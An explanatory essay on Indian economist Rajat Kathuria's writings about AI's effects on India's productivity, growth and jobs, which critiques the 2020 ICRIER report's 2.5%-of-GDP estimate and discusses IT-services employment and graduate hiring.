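# Rajat Kathuria on AI and India's jobs, productivity and growth

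## Who Rajat Kathuria is and why AI matters to India's economy

Rajat Kathuria is an Indian economist who works on regulation, competition and trade, especially in telecommunications and the internet. From September 2012 to March 2021 he headed the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a Delhi think tank. He is now a dean and pro-vice-chancellor at Shiv Nadar University. The fullest account of his views on artificial intelligence is *Implications of AI on the Indian Economy* (2020), written with Kedia and Kapilavai. They place AI in the same class as steam engines and electricity and expect it to make Indian firms more productive. They also warn that it will widen the gap between the owners of capital and workers, and between more and less skilled workers.

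India is a difficult place to test those claims. Its best-known modern industry sells software, customer support and back-office work, largely to foreign clients, and AI systems can now do a good deal of that work. But most Indian workers are on farms, in small shops or in other informal jobs. AI may benefit one group of Indians and harm an almost entirely different one.

### From telephone tariffs to digital policy

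Kathuria earned a first degree in economics at St. Stephen's College in Delhi, a master's at the Delhi School of Economics and a doctorate at the University of Maryland, where he also taught undergraduates. According to ITIF's *Rajat Kathuria*, a profile from his years at ICRIER, he then worked at the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) for its first eight years, from 1998 to 2006, as the telephone market was opening to competition. He worked on licensing, call prices and interconnection charges (the fees one telephone company pays another to deliver its calls). Some of his consultation papers became the basis for orders that TRAI imposed on the industry.

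He also taught managerial economics and international trade for more than twelve years at the International Management Institute in New Delhi, and consulted for the World Bank. ICRIER's *Dr. Rajat Kathuria* also lists research for the International Labour Organization, the UN's trade and development body UNCTAD and the Asian Development Bank. He was a founder member of the Broadband Society for Universal Access and is still a visiting professor at ICRIER. Shiv Nadar University's *Professor Rajat Kathuria* lists his membership of an industry committee on trade policy and of the State Bank of India's research advisory council. India's World's *Rajat Kathuria* records that he co-chaired the digital task force of the T20, the group of think tanks that advises the G20 governments, during India's G20 presidency.

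### The writings and talks

Six items from 2017 to 2025 bear on AI and the economy, some of them only at the edges:

- *Future of Work in a Digital Era*, ICRIER, December 2017, with Mansi Kedia, Gangesh Varma, Kaushambi Bagchi and Saumitra Khullar. Kathuria, Kedia and colleagues (2017) studied online freelancing and "microwork", meaning small paid tasks done over the internet.
- "Walking the digital financial tightrope", *Business Standard*, April 2018. This newspaper column concerns the Reserve Bank of India's wish for unrestricted access to payment companies' data.
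- *The Future of Work* (2018), slides for a talk, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, hosts on its site. They cover automation, employment and policy, and name no co-author.
- *Implications of AI on the Indian Economy*, ICRIER, July 2020, with Mansi Kedia and Sashank Kapilavai, on what AI does to productivity and growth.
- "Resilience and Inclusivity in Cross-Border Digital Supply Chains", a T20 policy brief of May 2023 on the part that trade and investment in digital services can play. T20 India's *Rajat Kathuria* names the co-authors as Jane Drake-Brockman, Pascal Kerneis, Harsha Vardhana Singh, Badri Narayanan Gopalakrishnan and Manjeet Kripalani.
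- "How exclusive partnerships shape the AI landscape and competition", *Business Standard*, October 2025, with the lawyer Isha Suri, on deals that bundle AI products with telephone subscriptions.

Three of these are co-authored research or policy papers, two are columns and one is a slide deck. The two columns were the only ones on *Rajat Kathuria*, his Business Standard author page, in April 2026, and neither is about jobs. Almost everything here on AI, work and growth is therefore joint work, and his co-authors share responsibility for it.

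The slides are the exception, and they begin with an argument about investment. A company deciding whether to build a plant counts its own profit but not the benefit to everyone else when a young person who was out of school and out of work finds a job. As a result, some projects that would be worthwhile for society never happen, and a policy that pursues only growth will produce too few jobs. Kathuria turns to technology only after making this argument, and he treats it as a source of both growth and disruption. Given that starting point, a forecast that AI adds to GDP will not satisfy him.

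The 2025 column, *How exclusive partnerships shape the AI landscape and competition*, returns to telecoms. Airtel, India's second-largest telephone company, had offered its customers a free year of the premium version of Perplexity, an AI search engine. Suri and Kathuria (2025) argue that a telephone company with hundreds of millions of users can pick winners this way, because people tend to stay with whatever service comes already installed. They compare the offer with Free Basics, Facebook's scheme for free access to a short list of websites, which led to the TRAI ruling against differential pricing of data. They think the deal is very unlikely to help a challenger to the largest technology companies, since Perplexity itself depends on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They say they are not hostile to AI but worry about who ends up controlling access to it. That concern would remain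 even if AI greatly improved Indian productivity.

### The 2020 report and its sponsors

In August 2020 the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation (EPFO), the government agency that runs retirement savings for employees, sent the report to all its officers. The covering letter in EPFO's *Implications of AI on the Indian Economy* (2020) mistakenly describes it as a publication of NASSCOM, the association of India's IT and outsourcing companies. ICRIER's researchers wrote the report, and NASSCOM and Google paid for it.

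In a disclaimer at the front, ICRIER says that the opinions are the authors' alone, that its dealings with sponsors are transparent and independent, and that it takes no corporate funding tied to a research area outside its own agenda. It also declines to endorse any sponsor's views or products. These rules are fair, but ICRIER doesn't say that sponsors had no part in the work, and in their acknowledgements the authors thank the Google and NASSCOM teams for "continuous support and guidance in helping shape the study". Both sponsors stood to benefit from a finding that Indian firms should spend more on software and AI. This doesn't make the finding wrong, but it is a reason to examine the method closely and to give extra weight to evidence from people with no commercial interest in the result.

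Amitabh Kant wrote the foreword, which calls for early and sustained investment in AI. He was then chief executive of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, which had published a national AI strategy in 2018. Kant's call for investment also appears, almost word for word, as the abstract in the research catalogue EconPapers, where a reader would naturally mistake it for the authors' own summary.

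The 58-page report introduces AI and then presents a statistical study of 1,553 Indian firms between 2007-08 and 2016-17. This study produced the much-repeated estimate that a unit rise in "AI intensity" (software investment relative to sales, as a stand-in for AI use) could return 2.5% of GDP. The report then covers interviews with thirteen AI companies, most of them young and small, and ends with policy recommendations. Kathuria, Kedia and Kapilavai believed theirs was the first comprehensive study of how AI would affect Indian growth. The report is now dated, as the newest system in its history of AI is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI trained in 2019, and its data on firms stop well before that.

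The argument rests on two economic ideas. The first is the *general-purpose technology*, which is used across the economy, keeps improving and makes other inventions possible. Electricity is the standard example, since it lit homes, drove factory machines and later made the computer possible. Kathuria and colleagues give two reasons why the gains from such a technology arrive late. Firms must first divert money and people from production to preparation, as when a company that buys computers also has to train its staff and rearrange its work. Official statistics also capture the gains fully only once use is widespread. The theory therefore predicts a few years of flat productivity figures, which may make it too easy to explain away bad news, since the figures would also be flat if AI were doing very little.

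The other idea is *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In its growth form:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in labour) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Suppose a garment factory uses 2% more labour and 2% more machinery than last year and makes 5% more shirts. The shares of labour and machinery add up to one, so the extra inputs explain two points of the growth, and TFP is the other three. Those three points might come from better software, a better manager, a run of large orders that kept the machines busy, or an error in the accounts. TFP is a residual, so tying it to any one cause takes further evidence.

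### An economy with two labour markets

Economists usually compare sectors by *gross value added* (GVA), the value of output minus the inputs used up in making it. A call centre that bills a client 100 rupees and spends 30 on electricity and telephone lines adds 70 rupees of GVA. GDP is total GVA plus net taxes on products. Services make up more than half of India's GVA, but they employ only about three in ten workers. Most poor countries that grew rich first moved people from farms into factories, but India's growth has been led by services and has moved fewer people out of farming.

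Economists measure the weak link between growth and jobs by employment elasticity, the percentage by which employment rises when output rises by 1%. HRKatha, a trade publication for personnel managers, cites a NITI Aayog study as saying that India's elasticity is between 0.2 and 0.4. At those rates, a year of 6% growth would raise employment by 1.2% to 2.4%.

Employment has nonetheless grown quickly in recent years. *India's Jobs in Transition*, from ICPP, the policy centre at Ashoka University, puts the increase between 2018 and 2025 at almost 104 million jobs, as the employed share of working-age people rose from 47% to 56.2%. Agriculture, still the country's largest employer, gained more than 40 million workers. Services gained about 33 million, with strong growth in trade and repair. Workers normally leave farming as a country develops, so it is a poor sign for productivity that agriculture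 gained more workers than services, though the households concerned may welcome the income.

Informal work is harder to count. Kathuria's 2018 slides show the informal sector as by far the biggest source of jobs, followed by government with 30.5 million and the private sector with 19.2 million. Those figures are old, and formal employment has grown since. But government and the private sector together accounted for just under 50 million jobs, and India added about twice that many between 2018 and 2025.

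IT services (software development and maintenance for clients) and business process outsourcing, or BPO (customer support, data entry and back-office work under contract), employ several million people, roughly one Indian worker in a hundred, but account for a much larger share of output. NITI Aayog's *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026) puts technology services at nearly 7% of GDP. AI threatens the industry's revenue because firms that bill by the hour earn less when the work takes fewer hours. In the paper's foreword, B. V. R. Subrahmanyam, NITI Aayog's chief executive, writes that AI is shrinking the income available from traditional services and pushing the industry away from hourly billing.

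Saved hours don't necessarily mean lost jobs. In *task displacement*, a machine takes over some of the tasks in a job, but the job may remain. For instance, software may draft a support agent's replies to routine emails and leave the agent to handle angry callers. A table in Kathuria's slides shows how much forecasts can differ depending on whether they assess whole occupations or separate tasks. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assessed whole occupations and put 47% of American jobs at risk of automation. In 2016, the OECD assessed the tasks within each job and put the American figure at 9%. For India, the slides give only a whole-occupation estimate, 69%, from Citi and the Oxford Martin School. Because the American figure was so much lower under the task-based method, India's 69% is better read as a ceiling for its time than as a forecast. That ceiling is also out of date, since all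 of these estimates are older than the language models that now write code and answer customers.

In the 2018 slides, Kathuria asked whether automation would make manufacturing a harder route out of poverty and whether production would move back to rich countries. He also hoped that poorer countries might "leapfrog" the usual path. To the extent that India has done so, it was by moving into services, and AI now raises the same question about office work. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) treats the outcome as open, since the technology sector could either lose jobs by 2031 or create new ones depending on what India does now. ICPP's *AI won't create India's jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026) is more pessimistic. Educated young people already face a shortage of middle-skill openings, and many of the new jobs are in low-productivity farming or informal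 services. If AI reduces the number of office jobs they trained for, they will be left mostly with this kind of work, which they went to college to avoid.

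## Does AI raise India's productivity and growth?

Kathuria and colleagues argue that AI raises India's productivity and growth, and they put the gain at 2.5% of GDP. Their reasoning is sound enough that economists in India still use it, but the number is wrong. Their regression supports a gain about a hundred times smaller, and its faults make even that figure hard to trust. Many Indian firms now use AI, but the national productivity figures show little effect.

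### The case for treating AI like electricity

The report assesses whether AI is a general-purpose technology using criteria from the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau. To show that AI is spreading across the economy, the authors list uses in eleven sectors, from crop monitoring to legal services. As evidence that it keeps improving, they cite the shift in research since 1997 from hand-built stores of knowledge to machine learning. They also credit it with making new things possible, such as automated fraud detection and self-managing power grids. They admit that no formal test exists and that the question will have to be settled in hindsight, and claim only that AI "has the makings of a General-Purpose Technology".

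Kathuria, Kedia and Kapilavai expect AI's gains to appear in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Their example is Ford's assembly line, which was a new way of arranging workers and machines. They expect AI to work the same way, through routines, coordination and know-how. The consultancy Accenture had instead modelled AI as a new factor of production, part labour and part capital. If Accenture was right, some of AI's contribution would appear under capital, and a study of TFP would understate it.

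The authors expect a delay before AI raises productivity, while firms retrain staff and rearrange work. They think it could be long in India because new technology is expensive, skilled people are scarce, and many firms run on old systems. Companies that are already digital will adopt AI first. Growth may speed up once enough other firms have followed, and again if AI makes research easier.

This is still a common way to think about AI in India. *AI and the Road to Vikshit Bharat* (2026), from the Delhi economic think tank NCAER, likens AI to electricity, highways and digital payments, and asks whether it will remain a private tool for efficiency or raise productivity more widely. The 2020 authors tried to answer a similar question with data.

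### From software budgets to GDP

No Indian database recorded which firms used AI, so the authors used AI intensity, a firm's software spending divided by its sales, as a substitute. They calculated it for each of 1,553 firms, year by year, from Prowess, a database of company accounts. A firm with sales of 100 million rupees that spends 3 million on software has an AI intensity of 0.03.

They then ran a regression, which estimates how one quantity moves with another while holding other measured things constant. In simplified form:

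TFP growth = constant + β × AI intensity + effects of firm size, technology fees, advertising, industry and year + error

The model estimates β, the change in TFP growth associated with a one-unit rise in AI intensity. The paper calls this a *fixed-effects* model, which removes permanent differences between the units it compares, so a firm that is always well run does not distort the result. The paper reports a positive and statistically significant β, and says that a unit rise in AI intensity raises TFP growth by "0.05%".

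A second regression, across 27 industries, linked TFP growth to growth in GVA. From it the authors concluded that about half of GVA growth can be attributed to TFP growth. They assumed that the same share holds for GDP and multiplied:

GDP gain = β × 0.5 × $2,690 billion

The last figure is India's GDP in 2017-18, and the published answer is $67.25 billion.

### The answer is a hundred times too large

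The $67.25 billion figure requires β to be 0.05, but 0.05% is 0.0005. A footnote meant to show the working uses a third value, 0.01, which gives neither result.

| Value of β | Where it appears | GDP gain from a one-unit rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Needed for the headline | $67.25 billion (2.5% of GDP) |
| 0.01 | Footnote to the headline | $13.45 billion (0.5%) |
| 0.0005 | Regression results | $0.67 billion (0.025%) |

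The regression results settle it. The coefficient on AI intensity is 0.0005 in the version of the model that the authors say they used. There would still be doubt if the study had recorded TFP growth in percentage points, but it plainly used fractions. TFP growth in the sample averages 0.005 and ranges from −0.098 to 0.235. Read as fractions, these figures mean that growth averaged 0.5% a year and ranged from −9.8% to 23.5%, which is believable for Indian industries over a decade. Read as percentages, they would mean that no industry's productivity ever changed by more than 0.25% in a year.

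So the "0.05%" in the text is right, if it means percentage points, and the headline is wrong. The multiplication seems to have used 0.05 instead of 0.05%. EPFO's covering letter lists the 0.05% and the $67.25 billion one after the other as key findings, so its officers received both figures with no sign that they conflict.

Multiplying by one half is doubtful too, though this mistake would make the estimate too low. In the growth formula, an extra point of TFP growth adds a full point to output growth if labour and capital stay the same. The gain shouldn't be halved just because half of past growth came from TFP. Without the halving, the corrected figure would be about $1.3 billion, or 0.05% of GDP.

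### Nobody raises AI intensity by one unit

Even a correct figure for a one-unit rise in AI intensity would describe something that almost never happens. Average intensity in the sample is 0.029, or 2.90 rupees of software investment for every 100 rupees of sales. After a one-unit rise, a firm at the average would be spending 102.90 rupees on software for every 100 rupees of sales. No manufacturer in the sample ever had an intensity above 1. A doubling of the average is easier to imagine, and at the corrected rate it would add about $20 million to a $2.7 trillion economy.

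The paper's other widely quoted figure has the same problem. It estimates that a government AI programme of 7,000 crore rupees (70 billion rupees, or roughly $1 billion) would produce an "approximate 1.3 times increase in AI intensity", worth $85.77 billion. This is a suspiciously high return of about $86 on each dollar of public money. The sum is the headline figure multiplied by about 1.3, so the paper has treated a 1.3-*fold* rise as a rise of 1.3 *units*. Starting from the average, a 1.3-fold rise takes intensity from 0.029 to about 0.038, an increase of 0.009 units. That increase would be worth about $0.6 billion at the paper's inflated rate and $6 million at the corrected rate.

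The average also hides an extreme case, a business-services firm with an AI intensity of 110, meaning that it invested 110 times its annual sales in software. The firm most likely had almost no sales that year. If every firm appears in all ten years, this single observation accounts for about 70% of the variation in AI intensity in the study, and for more if some years are missing. An observation that far from the rest pulls the regression line towards it. The coefficient of 0.0005 is roughly what would result if TFP in business services had happened to grow five or six points faster than usual in that one year. The study reports no estimate without this firm, so the "positive and significant" finding may depend heavily on this one observation.

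### Could this design have found an effect?

The study could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, so correcting its arithmetic doesn't show that AI is worthless to India. Its main weakness is that it pairs software spending by firms with TFP growth for whole industries. All 153 business-services firms in the sample get the same TFP growth figure in a given year, whether they bought new software or none. If one of them used software to double its productivity, the industry's figure would barely move. The study has more than 1,500 firms but at most 260 different outcomes, one for each of 26 industries in each of ten years, and those for the last year were extrapolated from earlier ones. The study mentions no correction for firms sharing the same outcome, and without one the result will look more certain than it is.

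The direction of causation is also uncertain. Firms in a booming industry have money for software, so growth may cause the spending rather than result from it. Falling sales can also raise AI intensity without any new purchase, because sales are the denominator. Kathuria, Kedia and Kapilavai say that their fixed effects remove *any* unobserved differences, but fixed effects remove only those that stay constant over time. For the second regression, they add that a scatter plot rules out the problem because it shows no correlation between the model's predictions and its errors. Ordinary regression guarantees that result whatever the direction of causation, so the plot cannot test for the problem.

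The finding is also limited because the sample includes only companies that had invested in software, so there is no comparison with firms that hadn't. The paper compares software spending with TFP growth in the same year, which fits badly with its own theory that gains are delayed. A study built on that theory would look for an effect several years after the spending. The paper instead places its promised 2.5% of GDP "in the immediate term".

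Another problem is that the study uses software spending as a stand-in for AI, so payroll packages and accounting databases count as AI. The authors concede that this spending "may not accurately measure the impacts of AI", but defend it as perhaps the best available measure because AI needs much of the same equipment and skill. They add that it indicates which firms could adopt AI later. That is a fair defence of a study of readiness for AI, but the authors also say that their results "unambiguously establish" a link between AI adoption and growth, subject to their caveats. They found no upward trend in AI intensity between 2008 and 2017, even though machine learning advanced enormously in those years, which suggests that their measure is probably capturing something other than AI.

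The best reply on the paper's behalf is that a noisy proxy usually pulls an estimate towards zero, so the true effect of AI could be much larger than 0.0005. The paper also argues that national estimates hide big gains inside particular businesses, and its interviews with AI companies include examples. Nebulaa, which makes a grain-grading machine, reported cutting a 30-minute test to an instant one and its cost from 800 rupees to 200. Gyan Data, which predicts faults in factories, reported savings of 15% to 20% on a production line and a fall in foundry defects from 5% to almost nothing. These figures come from the companies selling the products, and none has a comparison group. Still, they describe actual tasks, which makes them easier to believe than an estimate based on a one-unit rise in AI intensity.

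### What India has measured since

The most useful Indian measurements cover computers and communications, not AI. In *New Digital Economy and the Paradox of Productivity*, Chattopadhyay, Sengupta and Joshi (2024) tested whether India shows the puzzle that the economist Robert Solow noticed in America in 1987, when computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They estimate that information and communication technology accounted for 5.0% of India's output growth in 1981-1990 and 13.2% in 1992-2023. This increase over decades is good support for the idea of a delay. If the economy grew by about 6% a year, the 13.2% share means that computers, telephones and the internet together added about 0.8 percentage points a year.

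Most of the data on AI measure how widely it is used. The IMF's *Business Growth and Innovation Can Boost India's Productivity* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of Indian firms already use some form of AI, well above the global average. Governance Now's *AI@Work* (2026) puts the figure at 87% of enterprises, citing an index by NASSCOM, one of the 2020 report's sponsors. But Policy Circle's *India faces AI democratisation challenge as economic growth slows*, citing a Microsoft report, describes the spread of AI as weak despite the country's digital networks. These accounts can all be true, because surveys of established companies miss most of the places where Indians work, and "some form of AI" may cover anything from a redesigned factory to a single clerk using a chatbot.

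The IMF's other findings suggest that the clerk is closer to the typical case. Few Indian firms do research, few adopt foreign technology, and small firms find it hard to grow. According to the 2020 theory, the large gains come from reorganising a business around a technology, which these firms are least able to do. High adoption with little effect on productivity is about what the theory would predict for India in 2026.

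Some commentators think AI is already producing gains that don't show up in the statistics. In Rediff's *Is AI Really Boosting India's Economy?* (2026), Nishant Sahdev points to quicker decisions, earlier correction of errors and fewer rounds of coordination, and says little of this appears in GDP or labour productivity data. The Pioneer's *Why AI’s Productivity Gains Are Invisible in India’s Official Numbers* makes a similar case using the example of IT companies, whose executives reported in 2024 that some tasks took 20% to 30% less time while revenue grew slowly.

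This can happen when suppliers bill by the hour. Suppose a project billed at $30 an hour used to take 100 hours and now takes 75. The supplier's revenue falls from $3,000 to $2,250, and revenue per hour stays at $30. The client gets the same software for less money, but measured productivity doesn't change unless statisticians adjust for the lower price of a finished project. When the client is abroad, much of the benefit also leaves India.

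This explains some of the missing gains, but only in work that firms bill by the hour. If AI saved Indian companies large amounts on their own operations, profits or output per worker should eventually rise. The executives' figures also cover only selected tasks, not the whole working day. A programmer who writes code in 25% less time but spends half the day in meetings saves an eighth of the day.

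A change in how firms pay for AI will make measurement harder. Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026) reports that AI spending is moving from capital investment to running costs, as companies rent AI services instead of buying software. Renting should speed adoption, because a firm needs less money up front. But the 2020 study counts only investment, so repeating it with today's accounts would miss much of this spending and could show an AI intensity close to zero for an Indian firm that relies heavily on AI.

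### Forecasts of what AI will add

The available growth figures are projections, and most are upper limits. Tom Orlik, chief economist of Bloomberg Economics, says in Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026) that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to India's annual GDP growth. An older study by the consultancy BCG and the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad put the limit at 1.4 points. An Indian presentation to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, projects that AI could raise productivity by up to 5.4% by 2030, or about one point a year if spread over five years. NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, calls AI a possible "decisive lever" for reaching 8% annual growth in *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), but 8% is the government's target, not an estimate of AI's effect.

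Orlik's is the most recent of these and the lowest of the growth forecasts, but it is still ambitious. An extra 0.9 points a year would be slightly more than the roughly 0.8 points that computers and communications contributed over three decades. The IMF calculates that lifting India to the 90th percentile of emerging markets on a broad set of innovation measures could raise productivity growth by almost 0.6 points, or nearly 40% of its long-term average. To add 0.9 points, AI alone would have to contribute more than all those improvements together. It might, since AI is spreading faster than computers did and can do a much wider range of work, but many more Indian firms would have to reorganise around it.

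The government's economists are more guarded than its planners. The AI chapter of the *Economic Survey 2025-26* opens with a section on what is known and what isn't, and treats the benefits as dependent on how India chooses to use the technology. Orlik expects the gains to start reaching incomes in about five years. Srikanth Velamakanni, NASSCOM's chief, told an industry conference in September 2026 that Indian companies had five to ten years of work ahead just to put existing AI to use. If Indian productivity growth has not picked up by the mid-2030s, a slow start will no longer be a good explanation.

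## What AI does to jobs in IT services and outsourcing

Kathuria and his co-authors think that AI replaces labour, but that employment can still grow if lower prices attract enough new work. That reasoning is sound, but the new work now seems insufficient in India's IT industry, because revenue is still rising while the biggest firms hire far fewer graduates. The 2020 report also misjudged which office jobs were safe, most seriously by overlooking programmers.

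### From factories to office tasks

Kathuria gives his own views on employment mainly in his 2018 talk. The ITIF slides present AI as one of several disruptive technologies, along with big data analytics, nanomaterials and 3D printing. His main concern is young people. He counts 260 million worldwide who are neither in school nor in work, and puts youth unemployment at 2.4 times the overall rate. His questions about automation mostly concern factories.

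By July 2020 Kathuria had shifted his attention from factories to offices, and from whole occupations to the tasks within them. Kathuria, Kedia and Kapilavai write that AI's effect on employment will depend on how organisations use it and train their staff. The talk started from a shortage of jobs, while the report starts from growth and treats jobs as a problem for policy to manage. Google and NASSCOM had sponsored a study of AI's growth potential, which may explain the new emphasis better than a change of mind.

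The report's recommendations still use the older style of forecast, citing a prediction that India will automate 40% to 50% of its existing jobs. The footnote gives the URL of an article about India and South Korea, so a reader can't check where the number came from. Kathuria's 2025 column with Suri doesn't discuss jobs.

### When cheaper software saves jobs

In a 2020 paper, Kathuria and his co-authors call AI "labour substituting" by nature, and the first consequence they expect is more inequality. They also give two reasons why employment may hold up.

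Their first reason why automation can create jobs comes from the economist James Bessen. He argues that automation makes firms more productive, competition lowers prices, and customers buy more. If they buy enough, the industry needs more workers, even though each unit of output takes less labour. The second comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that automating some tasks raises demand for people to do the rest. A support centre that answers routine emails by machine can take on more clients, and then needs more staff for the difficult calls.

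Bessen's argument depends on numbers. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example, which bills $30 an hour and uses AI to cut a project from 100 hours to 75, completes 100 projects a year.

| Case | Price per project | Projects a year | Revenue | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $3,000 | 100 | $300,000 | 10,000 |
| Full price cut, strong demand | $2,250 | 150 | $337,500 | 11,250 |
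| Full price cut, weak demand | $2,250 | 110 | $247,500 | 8,250 |
| Partial price cut | $2,700 | 115 | $310,500 | 8,625 |

If each project takes 25% fewer hours, the supplier needs 33% more orders, or about 133 projects, to keep everyone busy. The total hours of work rise by an eighth if demand is strong but fall by more than a sixth if it is weak, even though clients order more software than before. In the last case, where the supplier keeps part of the saving as profit, its revenue rises by 3.5% while the hours of work fall by almost 14%, so the industry can grow while employing fewer people.

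The Core's *Markets take a fresh AI hit* cites an estimate by NASSCOM, the industry's trade body, that industry revenue would reach about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, a rise of 6.1%. That growth would fit either the strong-demand case or the partial price cut, and we can tell which only from the number of workers.

Changes in client contracts suggest the less favourable cases. In an interview for Deccan Chronicle's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*, the speaker says that clients increasingly want the same results from fewer people, and are renegotiating labour-based contracts and consolidating suppliers. Bessen's argument requires clients to order more projects, and clients who want the same results are not doing that. The speaker calls this a structural change, and expects growth to stay in single digits for the next couple of years.

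Demand could still catch up, because many companies have old systems they would replace if the work cost less, and cheaper software might bring in customers who could never afford a custom system. But most clients are abroad, and a foreign bank that saves money on software may spend it on something that employs nobody in India.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument has a different weakness: it depends on there being tasks that people still do better than AI, and there are fewer of them as AI improves. If the same software can eventually handle the difficult calls, a firm that gains clients no longer needs to hire more staff.

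### What the AI companies said about their clients' workers

The 2020 paper's evidence on jobs comes from its authors' interviews with thirteen Indian AI companies. Seven reported no effect on jobs so far, but two of them expected losses: VideoKen, which indexes training videos, and Aspiring Minds, which screens job applicants. Aspiring Minds saw a risk to lower-level jobs but thought business growth might create others. Another of the seven, Nebulaa, said India's small landholdings made automation in farming impossible.

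Four others described some change:

- vPhrase, whose software turns data into written reports, said that its clients saw the potential to replace tasks in making and giving presentations.
- Genesis AI had cut the turnaround time for documents from a day to 20 minutes. Its clients expected more automation and more output per worker.
- Artivatic said that its fraud-detection and document-checking tools had changed how clients divided up tasks among their staff.
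- Artelus, which screens eye images for damage from diabetes, said that its product added to doctors' skills and made their work more intensive.

The authors' summary lists no effect for the remaining two, Agrostar and Vils.

This is thin evidence about outsourcing. Kathuria, Kedia and Kapilavai interviewed thirteen companies that sell AI, which have good reason not to describe their products as a cause of layoffs. Most had 50 employees or fewer, and none was one of the big IT exporters. Only Aspiring Minds listed BPO companies among its customers. The researchers acknowledge that the effects of these products might be quite different at a larger scale. The finding of "no impact yet" also comes from interviews held before the pandemic, when few Indian offices had much AI to use.

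### The 2020 report left out the programmers

The authors concluded that existing AI could replace only "routine and non-cognitive" tasks, by which they probably meant repetitive office work that needs little judgement. Economists who study automation usually call a task routine if it follows fixed steps, and cognitive if it is mental instead of manual. Under those definitions, the phrase covers repetitive physical work such as packing boxes.

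Even on the looser reading, the report's own interviews contradict its claim. Reading a medical scan and writing a commentary on financial data both take judgement, and Artelus and vPhrase were already selling software for these tasks. The report's list of exposed jobs also contradicts the claim, since it includes financial analysts, whose work also takes judgement.

The claim is now out of date. Mint's *Factories to the fore* describes AI agents that can write code, manage workflows and process claims on their own, and notes that much of what India's IT sector sells is work of this kind. The 2020 paper also cites research showing that Indian work became less manual between 1983 and 2011 and moved towards analysis and dealing with people. It treats this shift as a warning of inequality between skilled and unskilled workers. The shift now raises a second concern, because AI has since learned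 to do the work that India was moving into.

The 2020 report's list of exposed occupations has held up better. Citing a skills report, it names data-entry clerks, cashiers, financial analysts, telemarketers and customer-service staff. Outlook India's *The Transformer* also puts data-entry operators, customer-service representatives and financial analysts among the most exposed, but adds marketing professionals and computer programmers. Leaving out programmers was a large mistake for India, because the IT industry built its exports on their work. The 2020 report also predicted that transport would be among the first sectors to automate, while Outlook India now counts transport jobs as relatively resistant.

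Both lists show what AI could do, but a job can be highly exposed for years before anyone loses it. CeSPI's *The impact of AI on Indian economy*, for example, says chatbots could destroy many Indian call-centre jobs, but that the Indian case needs more research. It also describes an opposite effect, in which AI helps people work remotely for offices in countries whose language they don't speak. The paper cites a study of Japan by Richard Baldwin and Toshihiro Okubo, who found that firms investing more in AI software also tended to invest more in software for remote work.

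With good translation software, an Indian agent could serve callers in Japan as well as the United States. The benefit might not last, though, because software that can translate a complaint accurately is close to being able to resolve it.

### Data labelling was a weak hope

The 2020 paper described data labelling, which means marking up images, text or recordings so that an AI system can learn from them, as "a huge opportunity" for high-school graduates. Companies had begun to open labelling offices on the edges of Indian cities, and the work was easy to learn. The idea followed from Kathuria's 2017 research with ICRIER colleagues on small paid tasks done online.

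The report gives no job numbers, wages or forecast, and its only reference is to a news article. The argument also conflicts with the authors' expectation that AI would take over repetitive work, because labelling is easy to teach precisely because it is repetitive. A model that has learned to recognise pedestrians can label more photographs itself, leaving people to check the doubtful ones. This checking still employs some people, but it rewards experience and specialist knowledge, which someone straight out of school doesn't have.

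AI has created other jobs in India. In Business Today's *India added 311,000 AI related jobs since 2023* (2026), LinkedIn's India head, Kumaresh Pattabiraman, says AI engineering roles grew by 51% in the past year. This growth is real, though some of it may be existing engineers with new titles. It does little for the people discussed in the 2020 paper, because a school leaver can't become an AI engineer after a few weeks of training.

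### Graduates are the first to feel it

The clearest change so far is in recruitment. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) reports that India's biggest IT firms are hiring far fewer new graduates, as AI changes the skills employers want. Nithin Kamath, co-founder of the stockbroker Zerodha, thinks companies more generally are getting more done with fewer people, and that this is a particular worry for those entering the workforce, according to Hindustan Times' *Nithin Kamath flags AI impact on fresher hiring* (2026).

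AI may not be the only cause. Companies also hire fewer graduates when business is slow or when they recruited too many in earlier years. But revenue growth of 6.1% is not a slump, and clients' demands for smaller teams give firms a direct reason to recruit less.

A gradual decline would also appear first in recruitment. Mint cites a NITI Aayog warning that India's technology workforce could fall from 7.5 million to 6 million by 2031. That is one job in five, but less than 4% a year over six years. Firms could shrink by that much without dismissing anyone if they didn't replace everyone who left. Each year's graduates would then find fewer openings, though people who already had jobs would notice little.

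The warning had input from the industry, as the expert council for NITI Aayog's 2025 jobs roadmap included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra, IBM and Teleperformance, a large call-centre operator. NITI Aayog's 2026 paper on the industry describes a move from one-off coding to reusable products. A firm can sell the same product to many clients without hiring a separate team for each, so even if this shift succeeds, it may not bring the jobs back.

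Most of AI's effect on these jobs is probably still to come. The Government of India's *Economic Survey 2025-26* cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 firms, in which 88% used AI for at least one business function in 2025, up from 50% in 2022. Only 7% of the users had fully deployed it. Such firms are the Indian industry's customers, and few have yet worked out how much outsourcing they still need.

CNA's experts worry that the industry will later run short of experienced staff, because project managers start as trainees. Each company has an incentive to let a competitor pay for the training and then hire the trained worker. Kathuria argued in 2018, when writing about investment, that companies ignore the wider benefits of a new job. His point applies to recruitment too. If he is right, Indian firms will cut graduate hiring more than is good for the country, or even the industry.

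### Do entry-level jobs change or disappear?

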